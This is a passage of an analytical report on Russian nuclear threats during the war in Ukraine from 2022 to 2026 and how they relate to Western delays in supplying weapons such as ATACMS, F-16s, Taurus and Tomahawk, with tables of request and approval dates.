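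Washington tried to lower the tension by postponing, and later cancelling, a test of its Minuteman III long-range missile. But Russia tested a new long-range missile, the Sarmat, on 20 April, and Putin announced the launch himself.

Until September 2022, Russian officials used nuclear rhetoric mainly to keep NATO out of the war. In SWP's *Russia's Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine*, Horovitz and Arndt thought officials had calibrated their words to deter intervention, discourage aid and coerce Kyiv, contrary to the common impression that the threats were reckless. Officials kept repeating that any clash between Russian and NATO forces would risk nuclear war, and SWP (2022) found that the West neither crossed this red line nor questioned it. The CSIS team describes the period in much the same way.

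Officials also used the nuclear doctrine both to reassure and to worry people. On 28 March the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would use nuclear weapons only if the state's existence were threatened. He then recalled Putin's warning to outsiders and said everyone understood what the president had meant.

Russia's tone softened in August 2022, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met to review it. Putin and others repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, and Shoigu said Russia had no military need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia was then the only one of 191 states to block the final agreement, and the reassurances stopped.

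By September Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson and Kharkiv regions. Russia warned that the United States would cross a "red line" if it supplied longer-range missiles. On 21 September Putin promised to use "all the means at our disposal" if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff" (*We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*). At the end of the month he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that all of Russia's doctrines and strategies applied to all of its territory, including any it might add later. Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, called for using tactical nuclear weapons.

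Read literally, these statements extended a possible nuclear response to land that Ukraine was retaking. Ukrainian troops entered Lyman, a town in annexed Donetsk, the day after the annexation ceremony, and Russia gave up the city of Kherson six weeks later. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in either case. This is some of the best evidence that a line Russia had announced was not its actual threshold for using nuclear weapons, although Putin's phrase "all the means" did not commit him to any particular response.

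Starting on 23 October, Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, telephoned their American and British counterparts to allege that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations wrote to the secretary-general, and the defence ministry announced preparations to operate in a radioactive environment. Russian officials had made such claims since the start of the invasion, but they had never made so many at once or suggested that an attack was imminent. A large nuclear exercise took place at the same time. Western experts feared that Russia was preparing a pretext for using a nuclear weapon.

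The campaign lasted only a few days. On 26 October India's defence minister warned Shoigu against nuclear use, and the same day Putin said Russia had "no need" to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. A Russian diplomat repeated the dirty-bomb story on 27 October, and then the warnings stopped abruptly. On 2 November the foreign ministry reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Several things could have caused the change, including private Western warnings and pressure from India and China. CSIS does not try to say which mattered most.

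After that Russia relied more on policy changes. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and blamed American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, so the suspension mainly reduced the information the United States received about Russian nuclear forces. On 25 March Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, its ally to the north of Ukraine. He compared this to the United States keeping nuclear bombs in Europe for NATO allies to use.

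By March 2023, the Belarus plan had been under way for more than a year. On 27 February 2022, the same day as Putin's alert, President Aleksandr Lukashenko held a referendum that removed the country's non-nuclear status from its constitution. That June, Putin agreed to supply delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The deployment is therefore poor evidence of a quick reaction to anything the West did in March 2023. It also added little to Russia's military reach, since Russia could already hit the same countries from its own territory.

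Russian officials kept making threats in 2023. They objected to depleted uranium ammunition, F-16s and attacks on Crimea, but with much less urgency than in autumn 2022.

### The 2024 doctrine and the Oreshnik strike

In the spring of 2024 Russia held exercises with tactical nuclear weapons, partly alongside Belarus, and announced them to the Russian public. CSIS's *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now* calls this unprecedented. Russia had already withdrawn its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. That September, while Western governments were arguing about whether Ukraine could fire their missiles into Russia, Putin described a coming change to Russia's nuclear doctrine. He signed the new version on 19 November, two days after news broke that the United States had given permission.

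The 2020 doctrine had listed four circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons:

- reliable data that someone had launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them
- an attack on the systems that control Russia's nuclear forces
- conventional aggression that threatened "the very existence" of the state

The new text lowers the bar for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, which now has to pose only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also widens the condition about missile launches to cover a mass attack across the border by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones. According to the Ukrainian report *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group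 that assesses the war daily, drew attention to these additions again in November 2026. Another clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack, which plainly describes Ukraine and its backers.

Ukraine arguably met the territorial condition on the day Putin signed the doctrine, because its troops were occupying part of Russia's Kursk region. It has met the drone condition many times since. According to a headline that appeared beside Vedomosti's *Медведев* (2026) on 23 November 2026, Russian air defences had shot down 819 Ukrainian drones in 24 hours. The doctrine permits a nuclear response in such cases, but Putin still decides whether a threat is "critical". The looser conditions therefore give him more freedom to make threats without obliging him to carry any out.

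On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry several nuclear warheads, although this one carried none. Putin said the strike was a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles inside Russia. It did far less damage than an ordinary night of Russian bombing, so its main value was in showing European governments that Russia had a weapon that could reach them and that they would struggle to stop.

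Russia warned the United States about half an hour before the launch, through a channel meant to prevent nuclear accidents. This fits awkwardly with Schelling's idea of brinkmanship, because Russia tried to reduce the risk of an accident while still staging a frightening display. Perkovich's emphasis on fear fits better.

### Threats in 2025 and 2026

Putin said less about nuclear weapons after Trump returned to office. Baev wrote in October 2025, in *Putin returns to brinksmanship after new US sanctions*, that Putin had refrained from nuclear brinkmanship for about half a year while he hoped for a personal rapport with Trump. The pause ended on 26 October, when Russia announced a successful test of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin had first advertised in 2018. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin's Long-War Strategy* explains the timing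 as an attempt to regain Trump's attention after a planned summit in Budapest was cancelled. Trump appeared to shrug off the test.

Within days Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 5 November Putin told his officials to propose first steps towards preparing Russian tests. CSIS's *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling* connects this to the wider pattern of threats over Ukraine, but the connection looks loose, since Putin was replying to an American announcement that had little to do with the war. In December he returned to a more familiar kind of warning, telling NATO that a blockade of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, could cause an "unprecedented escalation" and a large-scale war (Russia Matters, *Russia Analytical Report, Dec. 15–22, 2025*).

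The most substantial physical signals of 2026 came in May. Russia held its Victory Day parade on 9 May without military vehicles for the first time, for fear of Ukrainian drones, and test-launched a Sarmat on 12 May. Hundreds of drones struck Moscow on 17 May. Two days later Russia began a nuclear forces exercise that it said involved 64,000 troops, 200 missile launchers and 13 submarines, eight of them strategic missile submarines. On 24 May it hit Kyiv and the surrounding region with a large strike that included many nuclear-capable missiles carrying conventional warheads.

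Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, see a strong correlation between these steps and Russia's humiliations. By their own evidence, the link is weaker for the Sarmat test, because preparations were visible in March, Russia issued airspace warnings in mid-April, and it had postponed the launch at least twice. They argue that the signal lay in how the Kremlin used the test, because it published a conversation in which Putin praised Russia's nuclear forces as superior to the West's. The exercise is a better example because Russia announced it suddenly, but Russia had probably planned some of it already, since 64,000 troops and 13 submarines are a lot to organise in two days.

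By the autumn Russian officials were sending quite different messages at once. Putin said on 1 October that the world was living through a dangerous moment and must make sure nobody ever used weapons of mass destruction. The Moscow Times headline *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026) presented this as a warning of nuclear use, but a researcher coding the statement could as easily classify it as de-escalation. In mid-November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

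About a week later Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons in a Moscow law journal. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, quotes him as writing that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. Medvedev also wrote that Russia had not needed to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, used that for its headline. The Serbian political magazine NSPM, in *Дмитриј Медведев*, highlighted his claim that if the West gave Kyiv nuclear weapons, Moscow would have to use its own preventively.

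ISW considers Medvedev's provocations part of a centrally directed campaign to get Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes on Russia. Later in November, Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to a European security organisation, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" with exercises near Kaliningrad. *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) reports that, the day before, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said Putin had assured American negotiators he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. If Kushner is right, Putin was privately reassuring the Americans while his subordinates made threats in public.

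### The warheads

Tests, exercises and the move into Belarus cost money and take planning, so they are somewhat better evidence of intent than speeches. But none of them is preparation for using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. CSIS estimated that Russia had 1,674 deployed warheads in 2023, fitted to missiles or otherwise ready for immediate use, but Russia is thought to keep its tactical warheads in storage. To use one, Russia would have to move it to a unit that could launch it, and Western intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing.

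No Western government has publicly reported seeing Russia do this for use in Ukraine. In May 2026, Matlé and Rácz noted that Russia had not pulled its troops back from the front, which they think ruled out a tactical nuclear strike there. That may be too strong, since Russia could strike a target well behind Ukrainian lines without moving its own soldiers. The lack of visible preparation is also weak evidence about Russia's long-range missiles, because it always keeps many of them ready to fire.

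### Setbacks, and other triggers

The CSIS team mainly concludes that Russia escalated its nuclear signalling when it was losing on the battlefield. Autumn 2022 fits this pattern well, and so does May 2026, with the reservations above. Other episodes fit badly. Russian officials were playing down nuclear use in the same month that Russia abandoned Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged some of the bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear force. This was a much more direct blow to that force than the loss of Kharkiv region, yet it came during Putin's half-year of restraint.

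Some of Russia's largest nuclear signals had triggers other than battlefield losses. Putin signed the new doctrine in November 2024 after American policy on missiles changed, while his army was advancing in the Donbas. The Burevestnik announcement followed American sanctions and a cancelled summit. Russia may signal most when it thinks it can still change someone's decision, which would explain why it signalled so little over Kherson once it had decided to leave. This is a guess, but it explains more of the cases than battlefield losses do.

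Coincidences are also easy to find in a war with so many events. Ukrainian naval drones sank a Russian corvette near Benghazi in Libya on 22 November 2026, according to ISW's daily report, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (Critical Threats, 2026). Medvedev's article appeared the next day. Someone matching threats to setbacks could count the two as a pair, but Medvedev must have written a law-journal article well before the ship sank. Uneven attention can also distort the record. Journalists and researchers paid far more attention to Russian nuclear remarks in October 2022, so they probably recorded some that they would have missed in a quieter month.

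Inferring the effect on NATO from these records is harder still. The Prague summary concludes that Russian signalling shaped Western decisions, but a count of signals cannot establish that. Suppose Russia objects loudly to a missile, and the donor sends it nine months later. In the chronology, the threat appears to have failed, yet the donor might have sent the missile after one month if Russia had kept quiet. Russia also has most reason to object when a delivery looks likely, so threats and deliveries would tend to appear together even if the threats worked quite well.

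Russia warned against direct intervention from the first day of the invasion, and no NATO country joined the fighting. CSIS accepts that the threats may have deterred them, but also that NATO may never have meant to send troops. Horovitz and Smetana's chronology can't settle the question, because it includes private diplomatic messages and classified assessments only where journalists later revealed them.

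## Which weapons and targets were withheld, and for how long

Russia warned against almost every new type of Western weapon for Ukraine, but donors eventually sent most of them. If the threats had an effect, it should show up in how long donors waited and in the few steps they never took.

Allison has made the fullest attempt to organize these decisions. He reviewed speeches, interviews and official statements by leaders in Russia, Ukraine, the United States and its main allies from February 2022 to January 2025. He looked for when a government announced a limit, hinted that it might drop it, or dropped it, and sorted the limits by George's four types: weapons, targets, participants and geography. This is a good way to find out what governments said they would tolerate. He acknowledges that it can't establish why they decided as they did, because the records of the decisions are still closed.

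The request dates below are those of the first well-known public appeals. Ukraine had often asked privately before then, so the true delays may be longer.

| System or permission | Requested | Approved | Delay | Main reason given for waiting | Russian warning | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zone | Feb–Mar 2022 | Never | Over 4½ years | NATO would have to shoot down Russian aircraft | Enforcing it means joining the war | Not tested |
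| Polish MiG-29s | Feb–Mar 2022 | Mar 2023 | About 12 months | Russia might see an escalation | Countries that host Ukrainian jets may be joining the war | Nothing distinct |
| HIMARS with 80 km rockets | Apr 2022 | May 2022 | 1–2 months | Longer-range rockets could reach Russia | New targets if the range grows | Missile strike on Kyiv |
| Western tanks | Mar 2022 | Jan 2023 | 10 months | Germany would not go alone; Abrams hard to maintain | A new level of confrontation | Missile barrage the next day |
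| Storm Shadow | Mid-2022, for long-range missiles in general | May 2023 | About 10 months | Ukraine had to promise not to hit Russia | Longer range means a deeper Russian advance | Nothing distinct |
| F-16s | Mar 2022 | May 2023 (training), Aug 2023 (transfer) | 14–17 months | Cost, training time, escalation | "Unacceptable escalation" | Nothing distinct |
| ATACMS | Jul 2022 | Sep 2023 (shorter range), Feb 2024 (longer range) | 14–19 months | Possible strikes on Russia; small stocks | A "red line" | Nothing distinct |
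| Taurus | May 2023 | Never | Over 3½ years | German soldiers might have to take part | Strikes on German factories | Not tested |
| Strikes just across the border | May 2024 | May 2024 | About 3 weeks, after a two-year ban | Attacks on Russian soil | "Fatal consequences" | Threat to arm the West's enemies |
| Deeper strikes | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | 6 months | Escalation; limited military gain | NATO would be "at war with Russia" | New doctrine; Oreshnik strike |
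| Tomahawk | Oct 2024 | Refused Oct 2025 | Over 2 years | America needs its own; escalation | A new stage of escalation | Not tested |

No donor approved anything on this list between June and December 2022. Donors then approved five items in nine months: tanks in January 2023, MiG-29s in March, Storm Shadow and F-16 training in May, and ATACMS in September. This timing is consistent with donors being most careful in the autumn of 2022, when nuclear use looked most likely. But donors also had reason to equip Ukraine in time for the big offensive it was preparing for the summer of 2023.

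### The first refusals

Within days of the invasion, Zelensky asked NATO to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The alliance refused on 4 March 2022. Jens Stoltenberg, its secretary general at the time, said NATO fighters would have to enter Ukrainian airspace and shoot down Russian planes. They would probably also have had to attack air-defence batteries in Russia and Belarus. Putin said the next day that Russia would treat any country enforcing a no-fly zone as a party to the war. NATO had already refused, so his warning can't have caused the decision, but concern about Russia's nuclear arsenal may well have.

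The Polish MiG-29s are a cleaner test, because Ukrainian pilots already flew this Soviet-designed fighter and Poland was willing to part with it. On 8 March 2022 Poland offered to fly all its MiG-29s to an American air base in Germany so that the United States could pass them on to Ukraine. The Pentagon declined, saying that intelligence agencies thought Russia might mistake the transfer for an escalation and that the jets would do little for Ukraine's air force. A year later Poland and Slovakia sent Ukraine MiG-29s themselves, and Russia did nothing beyond promising to destroy them. That doesn't quite prove the first decision wrong, because in 2022 the jets would have left from an American base only two weeks into the war.

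HIMARS, a rocket launcher mounted on a truck, came much faster. On 30 May 2022 President Joe Biden said the United States would not send rocket systems that could strike into Russia. The next day he approved HIMARS with rockets that fly about 80 kilometres, after Ukraine had promised not to fire them across the border. The same launcher can fire ATACMS missiles, which have nearly four times that range, so Biden's limit was on the ammunition. The Pentagon also altered the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, as the Wall Street Journal reported that December.

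### Tanks, cruise missiles and fighters

In March 2022 Zelensky asked NATO for one percent of its tanks. Poland and the Czech Republic soon sent Soviet-designed ones, but no country promised a Western model until January 2023, when Britain pledged 14 Challengers. Germany and the United States promised Leopards and Abrams eleven days later. Russian warnings do not easily explain this ten-month wait, because, as Allison notes, Russia complained less about armour than about weapons that could strike far behind its lines. Germany held back mainly because its leaders did not want to act without the Americans.

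Britain was also the first to supply long-range missiles. In May 2023 it announced that it was supplying Storm Shadow, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 250 kilometres, and France sent its own version two months later. Putin had warned in February that the longer the range of Western weapons, the further Russia would have to push the threat from its borders. Allison points out that Russia was already trying to do much the same thing. On 7 December 2026, according to Euronews' *Storm Shadow für die Ukraine* (2026), Britain promised Ukraine more of the missiles. Britain was bolder than the United States, which counts against Kroenig's theory unless Britain was relying on American protection.

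The F-16 took longest to arrive. Many European governments had argued early on that nothing should prevent the delivery of fighters, but the jets contain American technology, so sending them required American consent. Biden was still refusing in January 2023. He agreed in May to let allies train Ukrainian pilots and in August to let them hand over the aircraft. The first few reached Ukraine in the summer of 2024, more than two years after the first request, and about half of that time passed after Biden changed his mind. Training pilots and preparing airfields takes time, so a delay caused by fear can become much longer.

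### The four questions

In mid-2023 American officials told the Washington Post how they chose weapons for Ukraine. As Allison relates, they asked themselves four questions:

- whether Ukraine needed the weapon
- whether its forces could use it
- whether the United States had it to give
- how Russia would respond

Only the last of the four questions is about Russia, and it covers any Russian response, including non-nuclear ones. A bad answer to any of the four could stop a weapon from being sent. An official explaining a refusal could therefore cite whichever answer sounded best, so stated reasons are an unreliable guide to the real ones.

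The Abrams tank is the clearest example of a practical objection being dropped for a political reason. On 18 January 2023 a senior Pentagon official was still arguing that its jet engine made it too hard for Ukraine to run and maintain. Biden approved it a week later, after Germany had made it clear that it would not send Leopards unless the United States sent tanks too. In other cases a shortage or politics does hold up a weapon. In November 2026 Ukraine badly needed Patriot interceptors and knew how to use them, and NATO allies had paid for 48. According to Zelensky, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had not signed the release (Cook 2026, *Hegseth Called Out By Zelensky Over Delays To Missile Shipments*).

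The officials also described how they revised their answer to the fourth question. When they took a step and Russia did not escalate, they asked, "can we do the next thing?" This was salami-slicing. Sergei Markov, a Russian analyst whom Allison quotes, recognised it and said the Americans were cutting Russia's red lines into dozens of "small thin red threads". Allison thinks the method was too slow from early 2023.

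### ATACMS, from the first request to Bryansk

ATACMS shows the whole process, because the United States limited first the weapon, then its range, and then the places Ukraine could aim it.

Ukraine was asking for the missile by July 2022. That month Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said publicly that President Biden would not send it and that one of Biden's goals was to avoid heading towards a third world war. In September the Russian foreign ministry warned that sending longer-range missiles would make the United States a party to the conflict. Pentagon officials objected for another reason, saying the US Army did not have enough of the missiles to spare.

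Crimea made the decision harder. Ukraine was unlikely to accept a missile it could not fire at the peninsula, but Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly told a group of experts in early 2023 that an operation to retake Crimea would be a red line for Russia. As far as Allison can reconstruct, Biden worried that regular attacks on Crimea or Russia with American missiles might lead Moscow to respond as if NATO were attacking.

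By the summer of 2023 Ukraine was firing British missiles at Crimea, and Russia did not retaliate against Britain. In September Biden told Zelensky that he would send a small number of ATACMS. These were an older version that scatters bomblets and flies about 165 kilometres, roughly half the range Ukraine wanted. Ukraine first fired them on 17 October, at airfields near Berdyansk and Luhansk. Putin called the delivery a mistake that would only prolong Ukraine's agony.

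Biden secretly approved the 300-kilometre version of ATACMS in February 2024, after Russia had started firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine and new ATACMS had begun coming off the production line, which Sullivan said had eased the concern about American stocks. Ukraine used the longer-range missiles against an airfield in Crimea in April, a week before Washington admitted sending them. In June, fragments from an ATACMS attack killed people on a beach in Sevastopol. Russia summoned the American ambassador and promised consequences, but did nothing clearly different from its usual bombing of Ukraine. Russia had claimed Crimea as its own for ten years, so its response, like its response to losing Kherson, suggests that it would not necessarily escalate over attacks on territory it claimed.

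Ukraine was still forbidden to fire Western weapons into internationally recognised Russian territory. Zelensky had conceded in February 2024 that Ukraine had no right to use its partners' weapons there, partly because Congress was holding up aid and he didn't want to alarm its members. On 10 May Russian troops attacked the Kharkiv region from just across the border, where they could gather in safety. By the end of the month Biden had let Ukraine fire HIMARS rockets at them, but still not ATACMS. When Ukraine destroyed air defences just inside Russia, Moscow warned of "fatal consequences", and Putin asked why Russia should not arm other countries to strike Western targets. Allison doubts Russia could have done much of this, since it was short of missiles and was turning to Iran for more.

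Ukraine now wanted to hit airfields deep inside Russia used by bombers carrying glide bombs. American officials replied that most of the aircraft had already moved out of range and that no single weapon would decide the war. On 12 September Putin warned that allowing such strikes would put NATO countries "at war with Russia", because in his view Ukraine could not aim the missiles without Western satellites and specialists. Thousands of North Korean troops then arrived to fight in the Kursk region. Allison treats their arrival as the turning point, and in one passage dates the American decision to October. News of the decision broke on 17 November, and two days later Ukraine fired ATACMS at an ammunition depot in the Bryansk region.

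About 28 months had passed since the first request. Russia responded more strongly than it did to any other decision on the list, with its new nuclear doctrine and the Oreshnik missile strike, but it did not extend the war beyond Ukraine.

A donor can withdraw permission to use its weapons without announcing it. Allison records that in May 2025 Ukraine's allies revealed they had lifted all remaining range limits. That August, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had been blocking ATACMS strikes on Russia since late spring, while Trump tried to draw Putin into talks. In November 2025, Ukraine announced a new ATACMS strike on Russia. This episode does not contradict the theory that nuclear threats cannot reverse a decision, because no Russian nuclear threat came just before the block and the motive seems to have been diplomatic.

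### Targets that worried Washington more than weapons did

Some targets alarmed American officials even when Ukraine used weapons it had made. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit two radar stations that give Russia early warning of a nuclear missile attack. The strikes arguably met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. Washington stressed that Ukraine had built the drones, and an American official complained that the radars had played no part in the war and that Russia could think its deterrent was under attack. American officials also disliked Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian oil and gas facilities, even though Russia had destroyed much of Ukraine's energy system. The United States had not supplied the drones in either case, so officials were worried about what Russia might do, not about American weapons stocks.

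The bridge from Russia to Crimea carries supplies for the Russian army, but it is also a personal project of Putin's and a symbol of the annexation. Russia tried hard to make Western governments nervous about helping Ukraine destroy it, as Allison describes, and directed most of this effort at Germany.

Ukraine tested the geographic limit in August 2024, when it invaded Russia's Kursk region without telling its backers in advance. Its troops used Western armoured vehicles and artillery. NATO governments accepted the invasion as self-defence, and Britain confirmed that Ukraine could use British weapons there, though at first not Storm Shadow missiles. Putin announced an "anti-terrorist" operation and did not step up his nuclear threats. For three months, Ukraine could use Western vehicles to occupy Russian territory but could not fire American missiles at airfields behind it. It is hard to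 see why the missile strikes would have carried a greater nuclear risk than the invasion. They were probably treated differently because Washington would have had to authorise them, whereas Ukraine had invaded Kursk without asking.

### Taurus and Tomahawk

Germany has held back Taurus, a cruise missile with a range of 500 kilometres, since Ukraine asked for it in May 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said supplying it could involve German soldiers in choosing and programming targets, which would bring Germany too close to taking part in the war. Dmitry Medvedev claimed that if Germany supplied the missile, Russia would be entitled to strike the German factories that make it. In March 2024 Russian state media published an intercepted call in which German air force officers discussed how Taurus might be used against the Crimean bridge.

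Friedrich Merz called for sending Taurus when he was in opposition but has not sent it since becoming chancellor in May 2025. In October 2026 Germany promised Ukraine another €1 billion for interceptor drones and long-range weapons, while Zelensky was still asking for the missile, according to n-tv's *Selenskyj lässt bei Wunsch nach deutschen Taurus nicht locker* (2026). GAU, a website that tracks German aid, argued later that month in *Taurus KEPD-350* (2026) that Ukraine's recent strikes showed it still needed Taurus. Germany is therefore willing to pay for weapons that hit targets deep inside Russia, but not to send its own. Scholz's concern about German participation explains this better than fear of what the missile would do to Russia, although that concern is weaker now that Britain and France have supplied similar missiles for more than three years.

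The American Tomahawk cruise missile has a range of at least 1,600 kilometres, enough to reach well past Moscow. Zelensky asked for it in the autumn of 2024. *Трамп розглядав передачу Україні ракет Tomahawk* (Коваленко, 2025) relayed a Washington Post report that Trump had considered sending it in July 2025. Trump discussed the idea publicly that autumn. Putin said Ukraine could not fire Tomahawks without American personnel and that sending them would begin a new stage of escalation. He called Trump on 16 October, and the next day Trump told Zelensky that America needed its Tomahawks and that sending them could bring a serious escalation. Neither government has announced a delivery since.

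Russian pressure may have succeeded here, but the call is only suggestive evidence, and Trump gave two reasons. The same two, fear of escalation and American weapons shortages, came up in a 2026 dispute over Tomahawks for Germany. In June, according to Orlova's *US Set To Scrap Tomahawk Missile Plan For Germany* (2026), officials told Politico that Washington was about to scrap a plan to provide the missiles, partly because Moscow might see it as escalatory. УНН's *Пентагон планує скасувати передачу ракет Tomahawk Німеччині через росію* (2026) gave the shortages as another reason. Five weeks later, Washington approved a sale, according to Euronews' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany, Merz says* (2026). Either the fear of Moscow's reaction passed very quickly or it was never the main obstacle.

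Sorted by George's four types, most of the early limits have gone:

| Type of limit | Spring 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No Western tanks, fighters or long-range missiles | Ukraine has received all of these, but not Taurus or Tomahawk |
| Targets | Russian forces in occupied territory, with doubts about Crimea | Military targets in Russia too |
| Participants | No NATO troops in the fighting | Unchanged; a European force would go only after a ceasefire |
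| Geography | No Western missiles into Russia; no NATO patrols over Ukraine; no attacks from NATO airfields | Only the first limit has gone |

### No NATO forces in the fighting

Allison names three limits that Russian threats helped to preserve throughout the three years he covers: NATO soldiers would not openly take part in military operations in Ukraine, NATO would not enforce a no-fly zone there, and nobody would use airfields in NATO countries to attack the Russian army. All three follow from George's basic rule that the great powers' forces must not attack each other. Biden stated the core of this rule in May 2022, writing that the United States would neither send troops to fight in Ukraine nor attack Russian forces as long as Russia did not attack America or its allies. The American and Russian militaries had already opened a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes.

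The limit covers only combat that NATO countries acknowledge. American documents that leaked in 2023 listed about 97 special forces personnel from NATO countries in Ukraine, roughly half of them British, but not their tasks. In early 2024 Scholz implied that British personnel were helping Ukraine with Storm Shadow. NATO countries also supplied intelligence that Ukraine used in its attacks. Russia knew or suspected all this and did not treat it as a declaration of war. Both sides have found it useful not to look too closely at involvement that falls just short of the limit.

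Training inside Ukraine was the first restriction that a Western government tried to loosen. In the autumn of 2023 Britain's defence secretary, Grant Shapps, suggested sending instructors there, and Medvedev replied that they would be a legal target. Washington opposed the idea, including for American trainers. Victoria Nuland, a former senior State Department official, explained that Putin might bomb the training bases and then decide that he could attack NATO territory too.

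President Emmanuel Macron of France went further on 26 February 2024, saying that there was no agreement on sending Western troops but that nobody should rule it out. French officials said they had in mind jobs such as clearing mines, running cyber operations and making weapons, and that some uncertainty would help deter Russia. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, agreed, saying the West had made itself predictable by drawing its own red lines. Nearly everyone else distanced themselves from the idea. Scholz ruled out ground troops within a day, Britain and Poland said they had no such plans, and Stoltenberg warned that even a few countries acting alone would affect the whole alliance, because its members are bound to defend one another.

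Putin's spokesman said that sending troops to Ukraine would make war with NATO inevitable, and Putin spoke of a nuclear conflict that could destroy civilisation. A few weeks later, after the other allies had distanced themselves from the idea, Putin played it down. He said that foreign contingents would not change the battlefield and that he did not expect a direct clash, since Biden had promised not to send troops. In May Russia announced exercises with tactical nuclear weapons as a response to provocative remarks by Western officials. Russia made some of its plainest nuclear threats over a step that no government had decided to take, and said much less about the Western tanks that Ukraine already had. This fits the view that Russia cared far more about keeping NATO troops out than about any one weapon. But the allies' quick refusals also support the CSIS team's other explanation, that NATO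 never meant to send troops.

European plans have since moved towards a force that would arrive only after a ceasefire. In September 2025 Macron said 26 countries had committed to helping secure Ukraine at that point, on land, at sea or in the air. Putin answered that Russia would consider any foreign troops who arrived during the fighting legitimate targets. European troops were training for such a mission in November 2026. Waiting until the fighting stops avoids a clash with Russian forces, but it gives Russia another reason to refuse a ceasefire.

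### Poland's proposal to shoot down missiles over Ukraine

On 20 November 2026, during a large overnight attack on Ukraine, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland. Polish prosecutors said a plant in Dubna, near Moscow, had made them, and Russia rejected the accusation. Five days later, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine at Kyiv's request could count as self-defence. Poland also plans a no-fly zone along its border with Ukraine by early 2027. *Kremlin threatens 'symmetrical actions' if Poland shoots down Russian missiles over Ukraine* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that Polish pilots may already fire on an intruder identified by radar and allied intelligence without seeing it first.

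NATO aircraft destroyed Russian drones over Poland in September 2025, and Russia did not retaliate. Destroying them over Ukraine would be new, and NATO foreign ministers discussed the idea in Brussels on 2 December. Newsday's *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026) reports that several supported it, while France and Canada promised to consider it carefully. Estonia's foreign minister said NATO had to draw its own red lines and keep them. But Secretary General Mark Rutte had said the day before that there was no consensus. *After Russian missiles crash in Poland* (Katola, 2026) reports him saying that allies had been debating the idea for years.

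The American government had refused to supply Tomahawks, but it responded more favourably than one might expect. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a country has the right to shoot down a missile fired at it, and that he did not see why doing so over Ukraine would be controversial if Poland coordinated with Kyiv. He also warned that the war was in danger of spreading, apparently thinking partly of Ukraine's attack on a Russian warship off Libya.

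Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied on 3 December that such a decision would be "very confrontational" and would force Russia to take "symmetrical actions". He did not explain what these would be, but he complained that Ukraine used European airspace for its own attacks, which may have been a hint that Russia would shoot at Ukrainian drones over NATO countries. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that Hyatt quotes.

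The proposal falls between the limits that Western governments have dropped and the ones they have kept. Shooting down a missile would not kill any Russian servicemen, and the plan is much narrower than the no-fly zone that NATO refused in 2022. But Polish forces would be firing at Russian weapons in Ukrainian airspace, which no NATO country has openly done. Poland would also struggle to limit its fire to missiles heading for its own territory. Cruise missiles change course in flight, so Polish crews would often have to guess whether one was heading for Poland or for Lviv, 70 kilometres from the border. If they fired whenever they were in doubt, they would soon be defending much of western Ukraine, as Kyiv has asked NATO to do since the start of the war.

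## What officials feared in autumn 2022, and the limits on intelligence support

American officials have since attributed much of their caution to a few weeks in the autumn of 2022, when they thought Russia might really use a nuclear weapon. Journalists' accounts of those weeks, based on interviews, are the most direct evidence of why Washington held back, but nearly all of that evidence comes from people describing, and often defending, their own decisions.

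### The Ukrainian advance and the intercepts

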